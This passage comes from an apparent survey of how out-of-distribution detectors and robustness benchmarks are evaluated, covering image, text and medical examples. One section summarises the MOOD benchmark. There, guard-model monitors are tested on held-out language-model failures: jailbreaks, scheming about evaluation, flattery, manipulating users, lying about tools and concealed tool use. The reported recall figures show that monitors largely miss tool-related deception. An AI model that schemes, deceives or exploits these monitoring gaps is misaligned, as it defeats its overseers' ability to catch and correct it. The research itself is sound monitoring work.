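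Yang and colleagues found this pattern in the real rankings. The maximum logit placed the ImageNet-OOD images almost exactly where MSP did, but it placed misclassified ordinary images higher. This is an improvement for staff looking for new fruit, because the pear would only waste their time, but a loss for staff trying to prevent mispricing. Guérin and colleagues had already warned that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing monitors on OOD data doesn't identify the one that catches the most errors. They recommend judging a monitor by the incorrect predictions it discards.

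As in full-spectrum detection, the detectors also responded to style, especially the newer ones. The drawings and other renditions in ImageNet-R show known classes, so they should look more familiar than ImageNet-OOD photographs. All nine detectors did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 48.0% for MSP, 38.9% for energy and 35.9% for ViM. In another test, Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier was still 98% confident in the right answer, but the photograph's ViM score fell from above those of practically all the ImageNet-OOD images to above those of only 61.6%.

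Detectors can respond to style even when the network has learned nothing. No input is more familiar than another to a network with random weights, so AUROC should be about 0.5. It was about 0.5 for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors consistently flagged blurred photographs as OOD and accepted noisy ones as ID. This test requires no training, so it is easy to repeat.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* concludes that most methods still respond to semantic shift (new classes), although large covariate shifts affect them too. An AUROC of about 80% on ImageNet-OOD is also far above chance.

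### Uncertainty and distance as stand-ins

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that a classifier's uncertainty about which known class to choose does not show whether an input comes from a different distribution, and neither does the distance between the input's features and the training features. In their view, changing the formula will not fix this, because a classifier is not trained to represent what separates its own classes from everything else.

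In one case, they trained a ResNet-18 that distinguished aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. Telling cats from aeroplanes and trucks doesn't require any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. Logits couldn't solve the problem either, because the network computes them from the same features.

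Uncertainty is also an unreliable sign that an image is out of distribution. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so a classifier is rightly uncertain about them even though they come from its training distribution. Scores based on logits separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, classifiers were as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to no known class, as about ordinary images.

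Li and colleagues estimated how much of the error comes from missing information. They trained a linear classifier on features from both ID and OOD images, though a real detector wouldn't have the OOD images to train on, and treated the classifier's remaining errors as irreducible. That assumption is slightly too strong, because a curved boundary might separate some images that a straight one can't. They also found that much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. When they used OOD images to choose which directions in feature space to keep, detection with Mahalanobis distance improved by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so an engineer can't choose them without knowing what kind of OOD inputs will arrive.

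Learning the density of the training data instead of training a classifier doesn't remove this dependence. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which ordinary data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A model that has learned the ordinary density exactly flags points far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model wrongly centred far to the left treats points further right as more unusual, and its AUROC is 0.92. It scores higher only because the OOD data lie to the right of the ordinary data. If the OOD data had a mean of −2, its AUROC would be 0.08.

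Li and colleagues acknowledge that larger models help, but the improvement is slow. Even a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data had an irreducible error above 5% on ImageNet-OOD. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its OOD images from the ImageNet validation set and reports an FPR95 above 50% for every combination of a supervised model and a detector.

The best reply is to stop claiming that detectors find new classes. *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* argues that they should instead be used to detect subtle covariate shifts that make a network less accurate. On this view, a detector estimates how well the training data cover an input, and a network can't predict reliably without such coverage. In the paper's case study of software that outlines polyps in medical images, using detectors this way cut the expected cost per patient by more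 than 40%.

A detector can be worth using even if it answers the wrong question. If an error costs £100 and a manual check costs £5, checking flagged cases saves money if more than one in twenty contains an error that the check would correct, and a detector with a modest AUROC may achieve that. But Li and colleagues dispute the premise about coverage, since the training data didn't cover dogs and the score hardly reflected that. The ostrich shows the opposite problem, a large change in score with no change in the answer. Whether a detector pays for itself therefore depends on which shifts occur in a particular application, how often they cause errors and what those errors cost, so one case study can't settle the matter for other applications. MSP is worth including in the calculation because it found wrong answers well in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

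### Whether the model has really not seen the class

An OOD test also requires that its "new" classes be absent from the training data. Yang and colleagues found that some older test sets do not meet this requirement. ImageNet-O, for example, has images of pastry dough, although "dough" is a class in ImageNet-1K.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a less visible leak while testing a detector on scanned documents. The test treated memos as OOD because they resemble other office documents, which would make the test difficult. But the model had trained on memos, and the detector's reference set of "ordinary" documents still included them. The detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance.

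The detector scored poorly because it correctly classified memos as familiar, since they were in the training data, and the benchmark counted this as an error. After Balachandran deleted the memos from the training data, retrained the model and refitted the detector, AUROC on the same class rose to 0.911.

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so Balachandran also proposes a quick test for leaks. It compares a detector that uses only ID data with a linear classifier trained on labeled ID and OOD data. The linear classifier separated the leaked memos perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, because the model had learned to tell memos from other documents during training. A new class that is only difficult tends to be harder to separate, even with labels. For newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60, and the linear classifier reached only 0.88. The test therefore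 flags a leak when the linear classifier scores at least 0.95 and the best detector scores below 0.65.

Balachandran tested this rule on image classifiers, with 20 deliberate leaks and 32 clean settings. It caught 18 of the leaks and raised one false alarm. The most convincing comparison keeps the model and the OOD class fixed and changes only whether that class is in the detector's reference data. The best detector's AUROC was between 0.25 and 0.78 with the class included, and between 0.81 and 1.00 without it. All 52 settings come from four trained networks, so the error rates might differ elsewhere.

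The next step was an audit of 24 standard benchmark pairs, each combining one of the four networks with one of six other image datasets. The rule flagged only one pair, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. That pair had no leak, but it is unusually hard because the broad classes of CIFAR-10 overlap with the finer classes of CIFAR-100. The audit is reassuring about benchmarks that combine separate datasets, since a class from one dataset doesn't normally end up in the reference data of another. It did not cover ImageNet-scale benchmarks.

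A negative result from the quick test isn't conclusive. When Balachandran applied it to the memos using the model's ordinary features, it gave a positive result in only two of five runs, and the leak was obvious only in the special features that the original detector used. A more reliable test is to remove the suspect class from the reference data and check whether AUROC jumps. This doesn't require retraining the model, and it was correct for all 20 matched controls.

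### The colour of the ink

Even when a class or object is truly new, the result may depend on an incidental property of the examples. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions without ink, then tested whether detectors would flag photographs with pen marks on the skin. One detector, Mahalanobis distance, had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black.

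This is surprising because lesions are reddish, so red ink looks more like what the classifier has seen and one would expect it to be harder to detect. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counted basketball passes between players in white shirts. Many failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

Photographs with red ink might differ from those with black ink in ways other than colour, so Anthony and colleagues also edited existing photographs that show a colour chart beside the lesion. They changed reddish charts to black, and green, blue, black and grey charts to the average colour of a lesion. Most detectors still did better on the lesion-coloured charts.

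A test on chest X-rays gives stronger evidence that the classifier's task matters. Anthony and colleagues trained some classifiers to recognise enlarged hearts on the original X-rays, where hearts appear bright, and others on copies with darkened hearts. They added small squares of varying brightness as OOD objects. For classifiers trained on bright hearts, AUROC was on average 6.3% lower with the darkest squares than with the brightest. For those trained on darkened hearts, the trend reversed, and AUROC was 4.3% lower with the brightest squares than with the darkest.

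The study covers 40 detectors and seven benchmarks. On the real skin photographs, detectors that use hidden-layer features lost an average of 7.1 points of AUROC when the ink or chart was unlike the lesion in colour, while detectors that rely on the classifier's output or last hidden layer lost 1.5. This is probably because differences in the objects' colour tended to lie along directions in which the training features already vary a lot. Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to those directions, so a large change in colour could add little to the score.

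The missed cases mattered because the classifier's accuracy fell by about 20 points with purple ink and 9 with black. Randomly altering colours during training helped some detectors but hurt others, and a strong version lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.5 points. Removing the five feature directions most sensitive to colour helped feature-based detectors more consistently. Anthony and colleagues found these directions using colour charts, and removing them also narrowed the gap for ink. However, finding them requires examples of OOD objects in several colours.

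Some of the evidence is weak, because the two industrial benchmarks have only 16 and 18 OOD images, and the published figures for each detector come from its best settings, which nobody could choose as well without those images. But the check is simple. A supermarket that has tested its detector with a red glove on the scanner, for example, should repeat the test with a blue one.

### Scores that point the wrong way

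Text length can affect a benchmark result, as colour can for images. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, computed several scores from the activations of a small language model and tested whether they were higher for spam, hate speech and other unwanted text than for ordinary text. One score, which depends on how a text's token vectors spread out and drift inside the model, had an AUROC of 0.919 for spam. When Saghir compared only messages of similar length, its AUROC fell to 0.530. Another score's AUROC rose slightly, from 0.828 to 0.848, so length matching can change which method looks best. However, matching kept only 30% of the spam dataset, and the matched result applies only to lengths that both groups share.

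A second problem remained after length matching, because distance from ordinary texts did not identify hate speech. Saghir described each text by nine numbers summarising how its activations change from layer to layer. On held-out texts, a linear classifier trained with labels used these numbers to separate hate speech from ordinary posts with an AUROC of 0.644. Scoring each text by how far its nine numbers were from those of ordinary reference texts gave an AUROC of 0.444. Hateful posts tended to be closer to the reference texts than ordinary posts were, so a moderator who started with the most distant texts would tend to read ordinary posts first.

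The explanation is that distance depends on a group's spread as well as its centre. For any group of points,

mean squared distance from the reference = squared distance of the group's centre + spread around that centre.

Suppose that one number describes each text, the reference is 0, ordinary posts lie at −4, −2, 2 and 4, and hateful posts lie at 1 and 3. The hateful posts have their centre at 2, further from the reference than the ordinary posts' centre at 0. But mean squared distance is the squared distance of the centre plus the variance, which is 4 + 1 = 5 for the hateful posts and 0 + 10 = 10 for the ordinary ones. The hateful post is further from the reference in only two of the eight pairs of one hateful and one ordinary post, so ranking by distance gives an AUROC of 0.25. Ranking by the number itself gives 0.625, because the sign helps to separate the two groups and distance discards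 it.

The held-out hate speech followed this pattern. Its centre was slightly further away than ordinary posts' centre, which added 0.38 to its mean squared distance, but its tighter spread subtracted 2.08. When Saghir gave both groups the same spread, AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545. The same adjustment lowered the AUROC for spam from 0.742 to 0.636. Reversing the score isn't a general solution either, because the original direction is correct for spam, and choosing the direction separately for each task requires labelled examples of the unwanted text.

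Saghir fixed the procedure in advance and found the reversal again in toxic comments from another source and in ironic tweets, with AUROCs of 0.467 and 0.435. It did not appear clearly in any of ten further datasets. Five had an AUROC above chance, and five were inconclusive. The models had between 360 million and 4 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. An AUROC below 0.5 can indicate either a leaked class or a tightly clustered one. The labelled classifier helps to distinguish the two, since its score of 0.644 is far below the perfect separation that Balachandran found for memos.

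### MOOD and unforeseen failures of language models

Checking that a class is new is especially difficult for large language models. Their developers train them on vast collections of safety examples, so a researcher who wants to test a safety monitor on an unforeseen kind of failure can't easily find one. Any that did turn up would probably enter the next round of training. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoid the problem by restricting what the monitors learn from. Their benchmark is called MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution. (An unrelated benchmark, also called *MOOD* (2026), tests OOD detectors on predictions of the properties of materials, where even the strongest family of detectors had an average AUROC of just 0.553.)

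The study's main monitor is a guard model, a language model that reads a conversation and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. Feng and colleagues trained their own guard models on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, from which they deliberately left out several known kinds of failure. Those failures make up seven test sets. In four, the user's request is unlike anything in training. These contain jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests), false claims about software tools that failed or don't exist, concealed use of tools, and insecure code. In the other three, the user makes an ordinary request, but the assistant flatters the user to an extreme degree, tries to control the user, or schemes, meaning that it reasons about being evaluated and plans for harmful long-term outcomes.

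Feng and colleagues then checked for leaks by using a language model to search samples of the training data for each test set's defining feature. It usually flagged under 1% of conversations, mostly by mistake. They also confirmed that simple properties such as length were not enough to pick out the test sets.

Each monitor gets a threshold that flags 1% of safe conversations of the familiar kind. With a million such conversations a day, that would still mean 10,000 false alarms. The benchmark then measures recall, the share of unsafe conversations above the threshold. Feng and colleagues tested guard models alone and together with OOD detectors, adding the two scores:

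S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x).

They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so they needed no OOD data to set it. The OOD score is an average of perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, after rescaling. The results below are for a guard model with nine billion parameters.

| Test set | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% |
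| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Concealed use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |

The published averages, 38.8% for the guard model alone and 45.7% with both detectors, include the familiar unsafe conversations in the first row. Over the seven unforeseen sets, the averages are 31.3% and 39.2%. The gain is slightly larger on these sets (7.9 points instead of 6.9), but both monitors miss more than 60% of unforeseen failures.

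The gain is also uneven. Jailbreaks account for almost half of it, and the two tool-related sets and insecure code remain almost undetected. Perplexity works best when many words in a conversation are unusual, as in flattery. A lie about a tool may take up only a few words, and averaging over the whole conversation hides them. Feng and colleagues did somewhat better on concealed tool use when they added Mahalanobis distance without perplexity, but recall was still only 8.5%.

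Larger guard models and more varied training data are two possible alternatives to detectors. Recall rose with model size, but a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters, combined with a detector, matched or beat one about 20 times larger without a detector. To test variety, Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the seven failure types and tested them on the one left out. They compared these with a pool of guard models that had each seen only one extra type, and counted a conversation as caught if any model in the pool flagged it. Training on all six together helped considerably with scheming and concealed use of tools, but made little difference for most of the other types.

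Detectors also raise false alarms on inputs that are new but harmless. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, which was not in the training data. The guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance added, and 97.8% with both detectors. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's reference data reduced its false alarm rate to 7.6% without lowering average recall. The fix is easy once someone has noticed the problem and confirmed that the conversations are harmless.

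The Swahili result also affects how to read the recall figures. Every conversation in the seven test sets is unsafe, so a detector gets credit for flagging one even if it responds only to an unfamiliar format. ImageNet-OOD exposed the same ambiguity between what is new and what is wrong in image benchmarks. Swahili is the only harmless novelty in MOOD, so adding a harmless counterpart for each test set would help resolve the ambiguity. One counterpart could contain conversations in which a tool fails and the assistant honestly reports the failure.

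Feng and colleagues tested only a few kinds of detector, on models of up to 32 billion parameters. The underlying language models' pretraining data may well have included text about flattery or insecure code, so the failures are new only relative to the later training. Feng and colleagues argue that guard models learn what counts as unsafe mainly from that later training. The guard models' low recall on several of the test sets suggests that pretraining was not enough for them to detect these failures.

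## Running and reading a robustness benchmark

To run a robustness benchmark, researchers measure a trained model's accuracy on shifted inputs and usually report its accuracy on ordinary inputs for comparison. They don't retrain the model first or use a familiarity score or threshold. Interpreting the accuracy is harder than measuring it, because it depends on which shifts the benchmark contains, whether the training data contained similar ones, and how the benchmark combines results across shifts.

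### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

Many later benchmarks follow ImageNet-C, which also supplied the corrupted images for full-spectrum detection. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* by using software to corrupt the ImageNet validation photographs in 15 ways. The corruptions include three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, weather effects such as snow and fog, and digital faults such as pixelation. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 altered copies of every photograph. The copies keep their original labels, so nobody has to relabel them. Models may train on other distortions, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ones in the test.

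Some corruptions are harder than others. To make them comparable, the benchmark divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. If E_{s,c} is the error rate on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

CE_c = Σ_s E_{s,c}(model) / Σ_s E_{s,c}(AlexNet),

where each sum runs over the five severities. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, written as a percentage. AlexNet has an mCE of 100 by definition, and lower is better. A ResNet-50 scored 76.7 in 2019. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EasyRobust*, report 31.4 for a large vision transformer.

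An invented benchmark with only two corruptions shows what the average can hide. Each entry is the sum of five error rates, in percentage points.

| | AlexNet | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 400 | 200 | 360 |
| Fog | 300 | 270 | 150 |

Model A has a corruption error of 200/400 = 50% on noise and 270/300 = 90% on fog. Model B has 90% on noise and 50% on fog. Both have an mCE of 70, so the mCE gives no reason to prefer either, but model A is the better choice for a dim shop with a cheap camera, and model B is better for a shop where the lens mists up.

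The tie also depends on AlexNet's error rates. Averaged over the ten tests, model A's error rate is 47% and model B's is 51%, but they tie because AlexNet made fewer errors in fog, so each point of error there counts for more. Published results include milder cases where the model with the worse overall score does better on a particular test. For example, ResNet-18 has a worse mCE than a VGG-19 network with batch normalisation, 84.7 compared with 81.6, but makes fewer errors on pixelated images.

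A model can also improve its mCE by being more accurate on clean photographs. Suppose fog raises one model's error rate from 10% to 40% and another's from 35% to 45%. The first still makes fewer errors in fog, even though its error rate rose by 30 points, compared with 10 for the second. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error rate from its error rates on corrupted images before dividing. They found almost no progress on this measure between AlexNet and the ResNets. The newer networks made fewer errors on corrupted images mainly because they made fewer errors on all images.

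Even for a single corruption, a fall in accuracy gives only the net change in errors. If the checkout names 80 of 100 fruits correctly under the old lamps and 75 under the new ones, it may have made five new errors and no corrections, or 20 new errors and 15 corrections. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, distinguish these cases by pairing the two predictions for each image.

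They also used the pairs to predict failures in the physical world. For each of 44 classifiers, they took the images it classified correctly when clean and ranked them by the average probability it gave the correct class under synthetic corruption. They then compared the ranking with the classifier's results on photographs of the same images on a screen or in print. The lowest-ranked 20% of images contained 67% of the failures under mild screen conditions and 45% under mild print conditions. When they ranked the images by confidence on the clean image instead, the figures were 58% and 36%. Synthetic corruptions can therefore help to choose which images to test physically, even if the average score predicts little about a particular shop.

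### LAION-C and models trained on the web

A researcher who tests an ImageNet-trained model on foggy images can be fairly sure that its training data contained few of them. The same isn't true of models trained on billions of images from the web, where blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are common. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found images in LAION-400M, a large web dataset, that resemble the ImageNet-C corruptions. A good score on ImageNet-C may now mean that a model handles unfamiliar images well, or that its training data contained these corruptions.

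LAION-C replaces ImageNet-C's corruptions with six distortions that are too artificial to be common online. Li and colleagues applied each at five intensities to ImageNet photographs sorted into 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and fruit. They then compared the distorted images with web images using FID, which measures how far apart two collections of images are in a network's feature space. The FID was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

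They also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Participants looked at each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five intensities. The best model may not be the same in every row, and neither may the best person.

| Distortion | What happens to the photograph | Best model | Best person | Average person |
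|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of similar colour replace its tiles | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | Short line segments replace the original detail | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | Regions slide sideways and colours separate | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Neighbouring squares become lighter or darker | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric shapes | Circles, stars and squares cover it | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
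| Stickers | Patches of other photographs cover it | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |

The best single model averaged 67.5% over the six distortions, compared with 47.0% for the average person. The best human scores on each distortion average 55.2%, but they come from different people, since each participant saw only two distortions. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, but both are several generations old, so current models can probably do better.

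Low scores could mean that the distortions had destroyed the information needed to recognise the object. To check, Li and colleagues trained one vision transformer on distorted images. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, so the distorted images still contained much of that information.

High scores are ambiguous too. At the highest intensity, stickers cover more than 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that successful models identify it from the remaining background. A model that recognises a boat by the water around it could do well on this test but fail on a boat in a car park. Models and people also tended to make mistakes on different images. Li and colleagues did not establish which visual cues the models relied on, or why some models did badly on particular distortions.

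Newer benchmarks use other kinds of unfamiliar images. *OODBench* (2026) tests models that take both images and text. GPT-4o's accuracy was 93.1% on ordinary data, but 58.3% and 41.7% on two OOD sets.

### Natural, adversarial and rewritten tests

Corruption tests take little work to create because software produces the shift. Testing a natural shift requires gathering and labelling data from new places or times, as in the datasets collected in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020). In its iWildCam task, models name the animals in photographs from automatic cameras at locations absent from the training data. In FMoW, they classify satellite images taken several years after the training images, and the benchmark reports accuracy for the region of the world where the model does worst. Camelyon17 tests whether a classifier can find tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital, which may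 stain its slides differently.

Natural shifts are more realistic, but several things change at once. A new forest camera has a different angle, background and light, and it probably photographs a different mix of animals. If accuracy drops, the benchmark doesn't show which of these changes caused it.

Adversarial tests measure a model's worst-case accuracy, using changes chosen to make that particular model fail. Corruption robustness, as Hendrycks and Dietterich define it, is instead the expected accuracy over corruptions that are likely to occur. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, adversarial changes may alter each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range, which is hard for a person to notice. AutoAttack, a standard evaluation, combines four attacks and counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them.

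An ordinarily trained network on that leaderboard scores 94.8% on clean images and 0% under attack. As of April 2026, the best entry scored 93.7% on clean images and 73.7% under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the best robust accuracy was 42.7%. The robust accuracies are upper limits, because a better attack can lower them. One network scored 71.3% under AutoAttack, but a further attack reduced that to 64.2%.

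A fogged photograph has no exact equivalent in text, so language models need a different kind of test. GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark from 2024, turns primary-school arithmetic problems into templates and fills in new names and numbers. A problem about Ana buying four pears at 30p each might become one about Tom buying seven at 45p. The reasoning stays the same, so a model that had learned it should do equally well on every version. Models of the time were less accurate when only the numbers changed, and much less accurate when a problem contained an irrelevant detail. These results suggest that those models relied partly on patterns in familiar problems, but the results are weak evidence about current models.

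Corruption and adversarial tests use different images and different rules for counting success, so a model that scores 90% on the first and 60% on the second has not necessarily become worse at anything. It makes more sense to compare models on the same test, where their scores often follow a surprisingly regular pattern.

### Accuracy-on-the-line and its exceptions

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained or collected more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary data. On many datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a line:

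Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b.

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a one-point gain is harder to achieve. The constants a and b depend on the pair of datasets, not on the model.

Suppose that a = 1 and b = −0.5 in the fitted line Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a·Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b. For a model with 90% ID accuracy, Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28. Subtracting 0.5 gives 0.78, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of 78%. For a model with 95% ID accuracy, the predicted OOD accuracy is 87%. A five-point increase in ID accuracy therefore comes with a nine-point increase in OOD accuracy, without any special effort to make the model robust. If a third model had 90% ID accuracy and 84% OOD accuracy, its OOD accuracy would be six points higher than the line predicts. Researchers call this excess effective robustness.

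ImageNet-V2 is a set of new photographs collected in much the same way as the originals. Across 219 ImageNet models, the line relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on ImageNet-V2 accounted for 99.6% of the variation. Older methods such as nearest neighbours followed the same trends as deep networks. Training a model for longer or on more data changed both accuracies but kept the model on the line.

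The pattern has exceptions, some of which Miller and colleagues reported. On Camelyon17, models with 95% ID accuracy had accuracies at the new hospital ranging from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Adding Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relationship. On iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch.

Other exceptions are hidden inside test sets that appear to follow the line. Suppose that a fruit test contains 800 loose fruits and 200 in plastic bags:

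| | Ordinary data | Loose, shifted | In bags, shifted | All shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 60% | 76% |
| Model B | 90% | 90% | 40% | 80% |

Model B is better on ordinary data and on the shifted data as a whole, but worse on fruit in bags. It may have learned a shortcut, also called a spurious correlation, which is a feature that usually goes with the right answer in the training data but isn't a reliable sign of it.

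In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched real test sets for groups like the bagged fruit. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and looked for the subset of OOD examples on which models with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 overall, but −0.60 on a subset containing 77% of the images. The correlation was also negative on a subset containing about half of the online comments in a WILDS dataset. In PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings and sketches, the largest such subset was only 6% of the test set.

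A search for subsets with a negative correlation may find one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked each subset on models that hadn't been used to choose it. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the most frequently misclassified images, so the negative correlation wasn't simply due to difficult images. Choosing the OOD images furthest from the training images in CLIP's feature space failed to find the harmful subsets, which suggests that a detector based on distance would miss them too.

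The pattern did not appear in vision-language models used without further training. Their correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues don't consider this proof of robustness. The models' training data may have included all the images, or both halves of the comparison may have been unlike that data.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together because the test data in many popular benchmarks lack the changes in spurious correlations that would harm a model relying on them. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that the training data can also cause this relationship to reverse. Incorrect labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough.

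*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) gives an example in which the average favours the model that relies more on a shortcut. It compares two text classifiers on data where a cue about actors usually matched the label. One was trained in the ordinary way and the other with invariant risk minimisation, which is meant to favour features that relate to the label in the same way across groups of training data.

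| Test texts | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Without the cue | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Cue matches the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Cue contradicts the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

If the three conditions are weighted equally, ordinary training averages 73.4% and the other classifier averages 70.4%. But the other classifier is the better choice for someone who expects the cue to mislead the model after release.

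Accuracy-on-the-line also complicates comparisons between benchmarks. Two OOD test sets may rank models similarly only because both rankings follow ID accuracy. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) first predicts accuracy on each OOD test set from ID accuracy, then correlates the residuals. If the residuals are uncorrelated, good results on one shift provide little evidence of robustness to the other beyond what ID accuracy already predicts.

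### Predicting accuracy without labels

A supermarket that has just changed its lamps has thousands of new photographs but no labels for them. Several methods try to estimate a model's accuracy without labels. One of them, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses labelled ordinary data to choose a confidence threshold such that the share of inputs above it equals the model's accuracy on that data. ATC then predicts that the model's accuracy on the new photographs equals the share of them above the same threshold.

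The ten photographs used earlier to calculate AUROC illustrate this. The classifier got four of the five old-lamp photographs right, so the threshold must lie between the fourth- and fifth-highest scores, 0.70 and 0.40. Halfway is 0.55. Two of the five new-lamp photographs score higher than that, so the predicted accuracy is 40%, which matches the true accuracy. But the classifier got one of those two wrong, and it got another photograph right with a score of only 0.30. The method can estimate the number of errors correctly without identifying them. A threshold of 0.65 also fits the old-lamp data, but would have given a prediction of 20%.

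Another method predicts OOD accuracy from how often models agree with each other. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when models' ID and OOD accuracies follow a line, the ID and OOD agreement rates between pairs of models do too. According to *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), the two lines have the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an engineer can fit the agreement line and use it to predict OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. But with a spurious correlation, *Accuracy on the Curve* found that both relationships bend and agreement lies above accuracy. The prediction would then be too optimistic, because the models make the same mistakes.

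In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they compared the predicted ranking of the models with the true one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The table gives results for three of the better methods, and its last column shows how many of the ten had a correlation above 0.7. COTT compares the model's predicted labels on the new data with the mix of correct labels in ordinary data.

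| Test set | What changes | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Synthetic corruption | 0.951 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Newly collected photographs | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 5 |
| FMoW | Time and region | 0.964 | 0.859 | 0.955 | 4 |
| iWildCam | Camera location | 0.669 | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.296 | −0.637 | 0.668 | 2 |
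| CelebA | Demographics | 0.392 | 0.162 | −0.825 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Demographics | 0.052 | −0.530 | −0.853 | 1 |

The methods did best on synthetic corruptions, which earlier papers had mostly used to test them. Agreement failed on Camelyon17, where accuracy-on-the-line also fails. A strongly negative correlation is worse than none, because an engineer who trusted the ranking would tend to choose the least accurate models.

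CelebA shows how this can happen. The task is to decide whether a person in a photograph is blond. In the training data, most blond people are women and most men have dark hair. The test set contains only blond men, and models often label them "not blond" with high confidence. A method that takes confidence as a sign of accuracy can then favour the models that rely most on gender as a shortcut. Yu and colleagues tested this explanation by applying five methods to one object class of PACS at a time. Each of these tests also covers only a subgroup, but without a strong spurious correlation, and the methods' performance did not collapse.

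No method worked everywhere. The four best use quite different information, so their success doesn't suggest that any one approach is right. Labelling a few hundred of the new photographs would be safer for a supermarket than relying on one of these methods, though it would take longer.

### Naming the cause of difficulty

OOD-CV, a benchmark from 2022, contains photographs of ten kinds of object. Its labels show what is unusual about each shifted photograph: the object's shape, pose or texture, its surroundings, or the weather. Researchers can therefore calculate a separate accuracy for each factor on real photographs, as they can for artificial corruptions with ImageNet-C.

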